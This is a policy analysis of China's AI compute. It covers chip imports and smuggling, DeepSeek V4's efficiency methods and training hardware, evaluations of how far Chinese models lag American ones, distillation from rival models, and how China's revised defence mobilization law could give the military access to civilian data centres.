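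Smuggling may have mattered as much as the legal trade. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, their combined peak computing speed would have equaled that of about a million H20s, each of which is 15 percent as fast as an H100. The low estimate would have added 7 percent as much. Courts have confirmed only a small part of this traffic. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from a Houston company and its owner in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips.

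Chinese companies can avoid importing chips by renting them abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres. American rules restricted the shipment of chips, but at the time Chinese companies could generally rent them legally from foreign owners. Moonshot faces the more serious accusation that it trained partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called this entirely unfounded, according to the market commentary *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026).

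| Company | What its own engineers have published | What others report or allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 10,000 A100s; 2,048 H800s for its V3 model | Banned Nvidia chips for its V4 model |
| Alibaba | 155,410 accelerators of several kinds in one study of its clusters | Training in South-East Asia |
| ByteDance | No total | About 230,000 Nvidia chips bought in 2024; training in South-East Asia |
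| Moonshot | H800s for Kimi K2 | Restricted chips abroad, which China's embassy denies |
| Zhipu | Ascends for an image model | A new data centre for Chinese chips |
| Xiaomi | No total | 6,500 accelerators at first, then a planned cluster of 10,000, according to the Chinese press in late 2024 |

The companies found these routes themselves. Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly already training models abroad when officials told the companies in 2026 to reserve Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations.

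### How DeepSeek got more from each chip

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, the larger Pro and the smaller Flash. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), explains how the design reduces the computation needed for each answer.

Much of the saving comes from sparsity. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but most of them sit in small "experts", and each layer uses only 6 of its 384 specialised experts, plus one shared expert, for any given token. Pro therefore uses 49 billion parameters per token, about 3 percent of the total. This reduces training costs directly, because learning from a token adds about four calculations per parameter to the two for processing it:

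training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

DeepSeek trained Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token would have taken 33 times as many. (The real advantage is smaller, because a model that used all of them would probably be better.)

Low-precision arithmetic saves both time and memory. DeepSeek did much of the training for its December 2024 model, V3, in FP8, which an H800 can process twice as fast as FP16. V4 also stores its experts in FP4, which uses four bits per number. At that precision, 1.6 trillion parameters would take about 0.8 terabytes, compared with 3.2 in FP16. DeepSeek says FP4 does not yet make the arithmetic any faster than FP8, though it thinks future chips could gain about a third. Rounding errors can ruin a training run, so engineers keep the most sensitive calculations at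 higher precision.

The third technique reduces the work of attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with earlier ones. The model stores notes on every earlier token, so a long document requires a lot of memory for the notes and a lot of arithmetic for the comparisons. Some of V4's layers merge the notes on every four tokens into one. In a million-token document that leaves 250,000 notes, of which Pro uses only the 1,024 most relevant. Other layers merge the notes on every 128 tokens into one and use all of the roughly 8,000 that remain. At that length, Pro needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek's previous model and 10 percent as much memory for notes.

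The memory saving may be the more valuable one in China, because HBM is the part Huawei finds hardest to get. With a tenth of the notes, the same HBM can hold about ten times as many long conversations. DeepSeek also had chips run some experts while data for the next group was still arriving. This made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as with strong existing software, on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware.

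Scarce chips gave DeepSeek a strong reason to develop these methods, and state planning did not produce them, so US export controls may have done more than Chinese policy to encourage them. But companies with plenty of chips also want efficiency, and Google researchers were building very large sparse models by 2021. DeepSeek also publishes its work, so American developers with many more chips can adopt the same techniques. The techniques therefore help DeepSeek use its chips better but do not close the gap in compute for long.

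### What the published training cost covers

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 partly because of a claim that it had trained V3 for about 6 million dollars. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, contrasts this with the tens of millions that American companies were spending. The V3 technical report calculates the figure by multiplying the 2.788 million H800-hours used in the final training run by an assumed rental price of 2 dollars an hour, which gives 5.576 million dollars. The run would take 57 days on 2,048 H800s.

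The DeepSeek-V3 report said that its training cost figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of owning a cluster. At 30,000 dollars a chip, 2,048 H800s would cost about 61 million dollars, not including servers or a building. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H20s. DeepSeek has not confirmed that number, but if it is right, the V3 training run used about 4 percent of those chips, and the rest could run experiments and serve customers.

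The cost is therefore a reasonable measure of one training run, but a poor guide to the resources needed to build a company like DeepSeek. The same method gives a rough figure for V4-Pro. Its initial training needed about three times as many calculations as V3's, so at V3's efficiency it would have taken about 7.9 million H800-hours, or about 16 million dollars at the same hourly price.

### Which chips trained V4

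Before V4, Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's for the successor to R1, its reasoning model, according to an August 2025 report in the Financial Times. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on the Ascends, even with Huawei engineers working in its office. It went back to Nvidia for training, kept the Ascends for inference and missed a planned launch in May. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed unstable chips, slow connections between them and software weaker than Nvidia's. DeepSeek has not confirmed the story, but if it is true, state pressure slowed the company down.

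Unstable chips do much more harm in training than in inference, because one failure stops the whole run. A run on 10,000 chips stops about every nine hours if each chip fails once in ten years on average, and every 1 hour and 45 minutes if each fails once in two years. If each stop wastes half an hour, the more reliable cluster loses about 6 percent of its time and the less reliable one nearly 30 percent.

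Accounts of how V4 was trained conflict. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had trained the model on Ascends, and Tom's Hardware reported that it had used domestic chips. The technical report does not support this. Its section on the training set-up names no chips, and it mentions Ascends only as one of two platforms on which DeepSeek validated its method for running experts. The Hangzhou government had reason to celebrate a local company's independence, but its *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) claimed only that DeepSeek had tuned V4 for Chinese chips and checked it on both kinds of chip.

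Huawei made the narrower claim that its chips were used for part of Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. An unnamed senior Trump administration official alleged that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips despite the export controls.

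DeepSeek probably used Nvidia chips for most of the training, judging by the software in its technical report. The report describes replacing Nvidia's standard mathematics library with DeepSeek's own code for Nvidia chips, using a memory feature of recent Nvidia chips, and comparing results bit by bit with programs written for Nvidia. DeepSeek also wanted training and inference to give identical results, which is easiest on one kind of hardware. These details don't identify the chip model, so DeepSeek could have used H800s that it bought legally.

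Huawei's Ascend chips can run both versions of V4, and the company says they did some of the training of Flash. No one has shown publicly which chips trained Pro. Adapting the models for inference on Ascend took real work, and DeepSeek reportedly gave Huawei a copy several weeks before the release so that its engineers could optimise their software, but did not offer Nvidia or AMD the same opportunity.

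### The plan for Inner Mongolia

DeepSeek's next large purchase would keep the same division between training and inference. The company plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the plan cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei had confirmed the plan when the reports appeared in September.

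DeepSeek would use the 160,000 Huawei chips mainly to run models. It did not then plan to train on them, although Huawei designed the 950DT partly for training, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Huawei may need more than a year to deliver the chips because it is short of advanced memory and has other customers. The order is only part of DeepSeek's plans for the region, which amount to about a gigawatt of computing.

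At the September price, 160,000 cards would cost about 40 billion yuan (5.9 billion dollars). Their combined rated performance equals that of about 80,000 H100s. If they ran at a tenth of their peak speed, which is plausible for generating text, they could produce about 14 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro, a tenth of what all Chinese models processed daily in March 2026. With Flash, they could produce nearly four times as many tokens.

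The state has helped make such a plan possible by supporting the region as a computing hub and restricting alternatives to Chinese chips. But DeepSeek decided to build because it had customers to serve.

### Full training on Chinese chips

By mid-2026 engineers had shown that Ascends could train models of V4's size reasonably efficiently. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by the AI training platform team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of the finished V4-Pro on Huawei's 910C. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* cites the Shenzhen government as saying the cluster had at least 1,000 of the chips.

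With freely available software, the chips did useful work at 11.7 percent of their peak speed. The team raised this to 34.2 percent by dividing the model differently and rewriting the slowest routines. It also found that DeepSeek's attention method, which saves arithmetic, suited the 910C badly because fetching scattered data from memory left the chips' calculating units mostly idle. Attention took up about a quarter of the time not spent on communication.

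Ten thousand 910Cs working at 11.7 percent would need about four months for the calculations in V4-Pro's initial training, compared with six weeks at 34.2 percent. These times assume no breakdowns. The Shenzhen team took a model that DeepSeek had already trained and specialised it in planning problems such as scheduling and transport, rather than attempting the complete run.

In 2025, Huawei researchers reported that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a sparse model with 718 billion parameters, from scratch on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 percent of peak speed. Huawei had the advantage of working with chips designed by its own staff. Meituan, a food-delivery company, is a more independent example because it buys its chips. According to Outlook Business, Meituan claimed in June 2026 that it had trained a model on 50,000 Chinese chips, several times as many as CAICT considers necessary for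 a large model.

In January 2026 Zhipu, a Beijing company founded by researchers from Tsinghua University, released GLM-Image and said it had trained the model entirely on Ascend servers. GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters, 1 percent of the total in DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so it is weaker evidence about frontier training than Meituan's run would be. Zhipu had an unusually strong motive to use Ascend servers, because a year earlier the US government had put it on a blacklist that bars American companies from supplying it without a licence.

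Public money helped Zhipu more directly than it helped DeepSeek. In early 2025, when Zhipu was still small, investment vehicles linked to local governments in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in about 1.8 billion yuan. The company, known internationally as Z.ai, had revenue of 105 million dollars that year. Private investors later valued it far more highly, at 7 billion dollars when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and 65 billion by July, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The blacklist pushed Zhipu towards domestic chips.

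### How far behind the models are

Evaluators usually express the gap between Chinese and American models as a lag, the time since American companies released models of similar ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested each major Chinese release. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking ability. Epoch AI compared open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Because the leading open models are mostly Chinese, this comparison overlaps with the one between Chinese and American models but isn't identical to it.

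| Evaluator | Models | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, April 2026 | Reasoning | 3–6 months |
| CAISI | V4-Pro, April 2026 | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading open models, May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Zhipu's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Leading Chinese models, late 2026 | Dozens of tests | About 6.5 months |

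The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement over DeepSeek's V4. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) used its own tests, some of them unpublished, and found V4 closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results.

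| Test | V4-Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97 percent | 100 percent |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 90 percent | 96 percent |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, largely unpublished) | 46 percent | 79 percent |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 44 percent | 78 percent |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 32 percent, partly estimated | 71 percent |

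V4 nearly matches GPT-5.5 in the first two rows, where almost every strong model now scores above 90 percent, but falls far behind in the rest. To combine such results, CAISI gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. An extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro scored 800. That gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. A lag of eight months can therefore mean a large difference in what the two models can do.

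Popularity rankings make the gap between American and Chinese models look tiny. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best American models in web-page design tests on Arena, a site where people choose between anonymous answers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the overall gap at around 3 percent. This is probably the same kind of figure as the one Heffernan cites for March, when the top American model had 1,503 points on Arena and the top Chinese model had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the score, but that percentage is meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent. By the usual formula for such scores, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's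 answer about 56 percent of the time.

A week after its release, Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models on long hacking tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a web browser's engine, K3 never gained full control, while the best American models averaged 20 successes. CAISI had found a similar weakness in long software and hacking tasks when it tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking.

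Chinese models' lag on hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025, according to UK AISI, but the institute warned against assuming that this trend would continue. Two American models from April 2026 had just made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured, and the Chinese models had matched only the predecessors of those two. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the overall lag might grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chip systems and a crackdown on copying from American models.

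### Why the compute gap is wider than the lag

The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI compute, according to 80,000 Hours, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Part of the explanation is mathematical. Each step up in ability requires several times more compute, so even a large disadvantage in compute translates into a moderate delay:

lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

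Effective compute depends on both the number of chips and the efficiency of the methods used. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has argued for strict export controls, estimated that a sixteenfold advantage alone would give the United States a lead of about 13 months. This implies that leading developers' effective compute grows about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, doubling China's training compute would shorten the lag by only a little over three months.

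Learning from rivals could account for the remaining difference. The best-known method is distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is very cheap. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost 125,000 dollars at the 25 dollars per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6. They would contain 5 billion tokens, 0.015 percent of what V4-Pro learned from, but they could show it how a stronger model handles difficult problems. (V4's technical report also uses the word distillation for merging DeepSeek's own specialist models into one, which involves no rival.)

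Heffernan reports the institute's estimate that distillation recovers about half of the 13-month lag. The lag is proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio, so halving it is equivalent to reducing the ratio from 16 to 4. Distillation would therefore help China as much as quadrupling its training compute. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further and found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

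That probably overstates how much copied answers helped. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches nearly the same numbers but attributes the gain to "drafting", a cycling term for riding in a leader's slipstream. Chinese developers also read American research, buy similar training data and concentrate on methods that others have already paid to test. They would keep some of these advantages even if American companies blocked all distillation.

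The evidence on distillation also varies between companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 3.4 million of them to Moonshot but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are a competitor's accusations, and even if they are accurate, 150,000 exchanges seem too few to explain most of DeepSeek's progress. Distillation fits the uneven results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 better. The Decoder suggests it may explain the model's weakness in hacking, since answers are easier to copy than the skill of carrying out a long attack. But a shortage of compute for training on long tasks would produce the same pattern.

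Training a model on copied answers can improve it without adding accelerators, but accelerators determine how many people it can serve. If two countries have equally good models and one has 16 times the compute, that country can answer 16 times as many requests or spend much more compute on each. It can also run many more experiments. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week, according to 80,000 Hours. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

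DeepSeek's prices suggest that its supply of compute is tight. At V4's launch, Pro cost up to 12 times as much as Flash, although it uses less than four times as many parameters per token. DeepSeek said that it was short of high-end compute and that Pro's price would fall once Ascend 950 systems became available in volume. V4-Pro was still far cheaper than Claude Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both models always solved, where UK AISI calculated a cost of 28 cents per task for V4-Pro and 12.50 dollars for Opus. V4's cost advantage over GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar overall ability, was much smaller. CAISI found V4 between 53 percent cheaper and 41 percent more expensive, depending on the test.

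Open release helps Chinese companies work around their chip shortage, because foreign companies that download a model run it on their own chips. CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 in the cloud on Nvidia H200s and B200s, which DeepSeek could not freely buy. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely, and called their release a deliberate strategy backed by Chinese state policy and capital. The state does support open release now, but DeepSeek was giving its models away before Beijing made open AI a national priority. A young company with few chips and no foreign sales force had good commercial reasons to do so.

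## Military-civil fusion and military access to civilian computing

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, firms and infrastructure between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, including the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. Accelerators are harder to share, because no one else can use a chip while the PLA is using it. The policy's effect on computing depends on what the PLA can buy, what it can rent like any other customer, and what the government can seize in a crisis.

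### From Deng's arms factories to a national strategy

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to also produce civilian goods, partly to make the firms more efficient. President Hu Jintao introduced the term military-civil fusion in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study for the Georgetown research centre CSET (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the Party created a central commission for it with Xi as chairman. Xi wants civilian companies and universities to help the PLA, in addition to Deng's aim of having the arms industry help the civilian economy.

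Officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less in public. They more often write of an "integrated national strategic system", a phrase that also appears in the 2026 defence mobilization law.

The policy works partly through research agreements. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has agreements with the state aircraft and shipbuilding groups, and Tsinghua University has agreements with two state groups that make rockets and missiles. The policy also works through government investment. A former fighter aircraft designer founded the drone company Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and two provincial-level governments soon invested large sums in it. The company later sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system.

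Shared standards are less visible but may matter more for computing. If military and civilian systems store data in the same format, a civilian data centre can take over military work without first converting the data. In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Hoffman considers such standards a precondition for converting civilian technology quickly to military use.

### Requisition, contract and shared use

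| | Requisition | Supply contract | Routine shared use |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it is possible | After a decision to mobilize | At any time | At any time |
| Can the owner refuse? | No | Yes, in principle | Yes, within the platform's rules |
| What the owner gets | Compensation for direct losses | The agreed price | The normal price |
| Public record for AI | No known case | Thousands of contracts | No known military use of the national network |

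A law that allows a county to seize servers in wartime is not evidence that the army uses them today, and a contract for translation software does not give the army a claim on the supplier's chips. Foreign accounts often treat wartime requisition powers, military procurement and current military use of civilian computing as the same thing.

### What the mobilization law allows

China's legislature revised the National Defense Mobilization Law in August 2026, and the new version took effect on 1 October. It has 82 articles, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). The official text, carried in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026) on the Party website 党建网, defines mobilization as turning economic and social strength into defence strength.

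The legislature's standing committee decides whether to mobilize all or part of the country, and the president issues the order. The grounds include a threat to China's "development interests", a new term that can be interpreted very broadly. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, can begin the necessary measures and report to the committee at the same time. A data-centre owner could therefore receive an order before the committee has voted.

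Suppose a company owns a data hall in Hebei with 5,000 accelerators. Even in peacetime, officials can include the company in a survey of mobilization potential, which it must answer truthfully, completely and on time. The law also allows the state to collect data closely related to mobilization. The NDRC and military departments draw up a catalogue of construction projects and products that matter to defence. If they included data centres in it, the PLA could ask for particular features while a hall was still being designed.

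Some industries have further duties. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) lists telecommunications and cybersecurity among those that must support the military after mobilization and train beforehand to do so. These duties clearly apply to China Mobile, but less clearly to a company that only develops models.

Once the state has decided to mobilize, any government from county level up may requisition or expropriate civilian resources if stored supplies cannot meet the need in time, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國修訂國防動員法 經濟科技領域也納入動員範圍* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Owners normally get requisitioned property back, but not expropriated property. The state can also take control of telecoms, information networks and energy supply. Companies that provide technology, data or software for military production must put that work first, so an AI company might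 have to serve a missile factory before its other customers.

A separate law, the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020, English text from China Daily), requires governments to pay fair compensation for the direct economic losses that requisition causes. The owner of the Hebei hall could presumably claim for damaged servers, but customers whose training runs had stopped halfway would probably have a weaker claim.

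The law's chapters on planning, strategic reserves and military production never mention computing power or data centres. The omission gives data-centre owners little protection, because the government can requisition equipment, including servers. Article 8 refers only to "advanced technologies" and "emerging fields", and Lianhe Zaobao noted in August that officials had not said whether those terms cover AI. Datenna writes that Article 8 explicitly brings AI into the system, but it sells background checks on Chinese companies and so has a commercial interest in an alarming reading.

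Much of this predates the revision of the defense mobilization law. The 2010 law already required all citizens and organizations to accept requisition, as SHINE's *Mobilization law for defense meets key test* reported at the time. In *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, Thorne (2024) told a US congressional commission that the authorities could take private as well as public resources in a crisis. *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, concludes that the revision is not revolutionary but considerably widens the state's ability to mobilize technological and digital resources quickly.

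The most useful change for computing is probably better information about available resources. Shen Ming-shih, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Lianhe Zaobao that the key to switching from peace to war is knowing what resources exist and where they are. The April draft in NPC Observer's *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision* (2026) provided only for a data-support system for mobilization. The final text adds an express power to collect and use the data.

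The Chinese government already has much of the information it would need to mobilize data centres, because operators report their chips to it every quarter. The NDRC, which plans the computing hubs, also has a new department that handles the mobilization commission's daily work, according to the South Korean report Newspim's *중 국방동원법 전면 개정, 데이터·공급망까지 '전쟁 대비'* (2026). The NDRC could therefore combine these reports with mobilization records, though there is no public sign that it has. In December 2025 the head of Shanghai's data bureau briefed the city's mobilization office, according to the civil-defence newsletter 上海民防之声, but he spoke about the circulation of data and the city's economy.

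Chinese officials deny that the law gives the state unchecked power over companies. Lianhe Zaobao reported in September that a government spokesperson, asked by a journalist about Taiwanese firms' property and technology, said mobilization and requisition both have clear legal conditions and procedures. The law does set clear conditions and procedures, but the same government decides whether the conditions are met.

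### What the intelligence law adds

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies even without a mobilization. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Article 17 also lets their officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment and premises, which they must return after the task.

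An agency could plausibly use these articles to demand a cloud customer's records or access to a server. They are poorly suited to taking over thousands of accelerators for a six-week training run, because the law has no provision written for that. But the wording is broad, and a company that received such a demand could not tell its customers.

### Who sells AI to the military

The best public evidence on military purchases comes from McFaul and colleagues, who collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched by keyword, used language models to sort the notices and extract details, and checked a sample by hand. Their definition of AI is broad and includes drones and virtual-reality training as well as language models.

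The contracts went to 1,560 organizations, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that won at least two. They classed a company as a "nontraditional vendor" if it did not describe itself as state-owned.

| Type of supplier | Organizations | Contracts | Value, where published | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410, by calculation | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
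| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

As a group, nontraditional vendors won the most contracts but only about a quarter of the money. The two biggest individual winners were long-standing military suppliers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and the state defence group China Electronics Technology Group won 90. The leading nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including contracts for a speech-translation system and a decision-support tool. Its independence from larger companies is doubtful, because executives of the speech-recognition firm iFlytek were reportedly its real owners after iFlytek sold its stake in the company in 2021.

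Purchases seem to be growing. The PLA published 1,249 awards between May and December 2024, 20 percent more than in the same months of 2023. (The study gives the increase as 16 percent, which does not match its own counts.)

These contracts are weak evidence about computing capacity. The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million over two years. If the PLA had spent all of it on Ascend 950DTs at the September 2026 price, it could have bought about 14,500 cards. The average contract with a nontraditional vendor would have bought fewer than five. Most of the study's examples are contracts for software, simulators and drones, so the data show that the PLA buys AI products from civilian firms, but not that it rents their data centres.

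Only five of the suppliers are based in Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek. The companies with the most compute are not prominent in the public contracts, though they may sell to the PLA through intermediaries or secret contracts.

Public notices also leave out the most sensitive work. The data contain no classified documents, and more than a quarter of the awards have no price. Winning a public tender can lead to private invitations and contracts awarded without competition, which outsiders never see. State firms won 63 percent of the contracts they bid for and nontraditional vendors won 61 percent, which McFaul and colleagues take as a challenge to the belief that state firms face little competition. The comparison is weak because each notice lists only the three best bids, so the win rates leave out start-ups that placed lower or could not get permission to bid.

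The CSET report *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. It finds requests for AI in every domain of warfare, including tools that help commanders make decisions and programs that combine data from different sensors. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that many requests set short deadlines that allow quick and fairly cheap tests. Small software firms can compete for that kind of work without owning a large computing cluster.

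### DeepSeek in military hands

Military interest in DeepSeek is well documented. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models. The state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used a DeepSeek model and could drive itself on support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. These tenders and demonstrations show interest in the models, but not that commanders rely on them in operations.

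The clearest example of actual use is medical. In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA hospital had installed a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 to suggest treatment plans to doctors. The hospital kept all the data on its own servers.

The PLA can use foreign open models just as easily. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with PLA links had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military intelligence work. Meta replied that its terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them against the PLA.

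American officials go further and accuse Chinese companies of helping the military directly.

| Company | Allegation | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that it willingly supported military and intelligence operations. | It did not answer Reuters' questions. |
| Tencent | The Pentagon put it on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. | It called the listing a mistake and said it was not a military supplier. |
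| Alibaba | A White House memo, reported by the Financial Times in November 2025, claimed that it helped the PLA against targets in the United States. | It called the claims completely false. |
| Zhipu | The Commerce Department blacklisted it in January 2025 for helping to modernize the military with AI. | It said the decision had no factual basis. |

The official who accused DeepSeek said that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a military unit can order a server "able to run DeepSeek" without DeepSeek taking part in the sale or even knowing about it. The official also alleged that the company had provided services to PLA research institutes, which would be much more serious, but he published no contract to support this.

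### Why a military chatbot needs no national network

A military institute can run DeepSeek's V4-Pro, one of China's best models, on its own premises with no outside connection. The model takes up about 0.8 terabytes at four-bit precision. Nine Ascend 950DTs could hold it if each has 96 gigabytes of memory, and 16 would leave room for users' conversations. At the September price, 16 cards cost 4 million yuan, or about $590,000. The PLA paid almost as much, $572,622, for a single data-analysis system from PIESAT, a satellite-data company.

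Training a large model from scratch takes about 10,000 high-end cards for several weeks. If 10,000 Ascend 910Cs rented for 10 yuan an hour each, a six-week run would cost about 100 million yuan (15 million dollars), less than a tenth of the 1.1 billion yuan needed to buy them.

Even so, one of the country's larger data centres would be enough. The PLA could also afford its own, since the cards would cost about $160 million and outside estimates put China's military spending at several hundred billion dollars a year. A national pool would become useful if the PLA wanted to do several such runs at once, or needed extra capacity in a crisis when its own machines were full.

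The PLA may not want that much central computing, since a drone that has lost contact with headquarters cannot use a cluster in Inner Mongolia. An earlier CSET study suggested that the PLA might run AI on or close to its weapons because its communications networks are vulnerable.

### Moving a military job to civilian chips

If the PLA wants to train a model on secret sensor data in a civilian data centre, the company running it must first get clearance for secret work, which involves checks on its staff, premises and owners. A firm with foreign investors or customers might not get clearance, or might not want it, because being blacklisted by the United States can cost more than the contract is worth.

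China's law on state secrets forbids connecting classified systems to the internet or other public networks, so the data could not travel over the national network either. The operator would have to isolate part of the hall, and the PLA would have to bring the data in on disks or over a dedicated encrypted line. A national scheduler would lose most of its flexibility, because it works by sending jobs wherever chips are free.

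Software can cause further delay. Military programmers would have to adapt and tune their code for Ascends, as the Shenzhen engineers did with V4-Pro, but with fewer outside specialists to ask for help.

Finally, any chips the army takes would be unavailable to civilian users. By the same rough estimate as before, 10,000 of the 160,000 Ascends that DeepSeek plans to install could produce nearly 0.9 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro. If the army took them, the company's customers would have to wait or go elsewhere, and some of those customers might be factories that also supply the army. Chinese writers on mobilization recognize the danger. Hoffman quotes a March 2026 commentary on whether the country could keep mobilizing its resources through a long war without setting off wider economic and social risks.

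A peacetime contract avoids most of these problems because the two sides can prepare a separate hall in advance. This makes it much better than requisition for a secret training project. Requisition makes more sense for resources that can be used immediately, such as ships, trucks or a data centre that already runs the right software.

### Does the system work?

Hoffman thinks the system for converting civilian technology to military use is already making progress. She argues that Chinese AI companies are accountable to wartime planning and that the law treats a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an asset the state can mobilize. She was writing about the draft law. The final version further supports her argument because legislators added the article on advanced technology after April. The purchases from 243 nontraditional vendors also fit her view.

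Her case is stronger on legal authority than on practice, because much of it rests on statutes and military press articles, which describe what the PLA would like to be able to do. CPPR's *China National Defense Mobilization law*, an Indian analysis, predicts that the revised law will take several years to reach every level of society.

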